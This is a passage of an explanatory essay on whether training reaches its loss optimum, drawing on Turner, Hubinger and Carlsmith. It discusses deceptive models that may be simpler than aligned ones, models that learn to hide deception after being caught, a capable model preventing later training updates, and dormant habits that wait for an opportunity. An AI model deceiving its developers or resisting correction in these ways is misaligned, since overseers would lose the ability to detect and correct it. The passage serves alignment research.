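Δλ · ln n − Δℓ · n

Δℓ is how much lower the accurate solution's loss is. Δλ is how much more complex it is, measured by how narrow a region of parameter settings works about equally well. The accuracy term grows faster, so the accurate solution eventually wins, but the simple one is favoured as long as

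n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

In the rare context above, getting the prediction right lowers the average loss by 0.000005 nats. If each token counts as one example and the accurate solution is more complex by 1,000 units, the simple solution is favoured for the first 4.4 billion tokens. If the difference is a million units, the simple solution is favoured for the first 5.9 trillion tokens, about the number used in all of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. These complexity values are invented, and nobody knows realistic ones for a large model's goals.

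Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the aligned solution will be more complicated than a shortcut, because human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions. The shortcut could fit most of the training data, so a model might learn it even if the data specify the right behaviour exactly. Compressing a trained model could make this worse, because methods such as rounding its parameters trade some accuracy for simplicity.

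The simpler solution can be the better one. In one experiment, small transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. They first approached a solution that worked for new relationships, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the relationships in the training data. Stopping early would have kept the more general solution.

The formula also applies to deception. If a deceptive model and an aligned one have exactly the same loss, Δℓ is zero, and more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler model, which Hubinger thinks is the deceptive one. If deception raises the loss even slightly, enough data will eventually favour the aligned model, but early stopping might end training before then.

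The result describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and holds only approximately, for large n. The transformer experiment suggests that gradient descent can behave similarly, but it doesn't show that the formula gives the right crossover point for a language model.

### Loss as a chisel

All of these arguments assume that training is heading towards the lowest loss. Turner (2022) rejects this view in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, where he compares a loss function to a chisel. Each update changes the computations that produced an output, and the finished model is the product of all those updates. The loss doesn't have to describe what the developer wants, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front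 paws.

The model also doesn't have to want a low loss. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who points out that GPT-3 was trained only to reduce prediction error, yet a prompt can easily get it to select difficult examples that increase its error. Turner warns against confusing what happens in the limit with what happens in finite time. If he is right, predicting what a model will do requires knowing which updates it received and how they generalise, and a run that stops early isn't a failed attempt to reach the optimum. Turner expects updates in early and middle training to matter most, because a very capable model might be able to prevent later ones.

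Defenders of the older view usually call it a useful approximation. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares "training makes the loss low" to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's account to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. Turner agrees that for chess it is fine to reward winning without thinking about individual updates, but he doubts that this works for less clearly defined goals.

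Turner also admits that a precise theory of how updates shape goals is unlikely to arrive in time. He wrote that he would become more pessimistic if his approach produced no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

A later reviewer accepted Turner's description of training but drew the opposite conclusion about safety, arguing that developers have even less control over a model's goals if the loss doesn't determine them. That seems a fair objection to any optimism based on Turner's description alone. His account gives us one less reason to expect a model that pursues its training objective at all costs, but it also means we can't be sure that a well-chosen objective will produce a well-behaved model.

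### Does the limit return in post-training?

One objection is that pretraining is the wrong stage to examine. Developers can run extensive reinforcement learning on a limited set of tasks, which might bring a model much closer to the best possible score than any base model comes to the entropy floor. Arguments about the optimum could then apply to the finished assistant even though they fail for the base model. Post-training is also where Hubinger expected complex goals to make deception more likely.

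In 2023, Carlsmith had the opposite impression, that pretraining was the stage with less slack. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then, so his impression may be out of date.

However, a model can be optimised harder without reaching the limit. In reinforcement learning, a model's own actions determine which situations it learns from. Turner gives the example of someone who likes sweets and refuses to see a dentist. That person never experiences the consequences of going, so more experience of the same kind will not change the habit. Because the model's actions affect its data in this way, Turner finds it unclear what "unlimited data" would mean in reinforcement learning. Rare situations can also be missing by chance, as rare patterns can be from a small dataset.

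Developers can create the missing situations themselves, but Hubinger doubts that this would be enough. If they catch a model deceiving them and train against that behaviour, he expects the model to become more cautious about when it deceives. More optimisation might then remove only the deception that developers can detect.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle whether the limit matters again:

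- **Distance from the best score.** If reward on the training tasks is still rising when a run ends, post-training also stops early. If it has levelled off near a known maximum, arguments about the optimum have a stronger claim to apply.
- **Survival of small costs.** Developers could give a model a harmless habit that wastes a known amount of computation, then measure how much reinforcement learning it takes to remove it. Repeating this with smaller costs would measure slack directly and show whether a 0.1% penalty makes any difference.
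- **Survival of unused habits.** A habit that appears only in response to a cue missing from the training tasks costs nothing during training. If longer training leaves it intact, harder optimisation offers little protection against a model that waits for its opportunity.
- **Agreement between runs.** If repeated runs with different random seeds reach the same score but behave differently in new situations, the outcome depends on the path, and knowing the best possible score says little about which model a developer will get.
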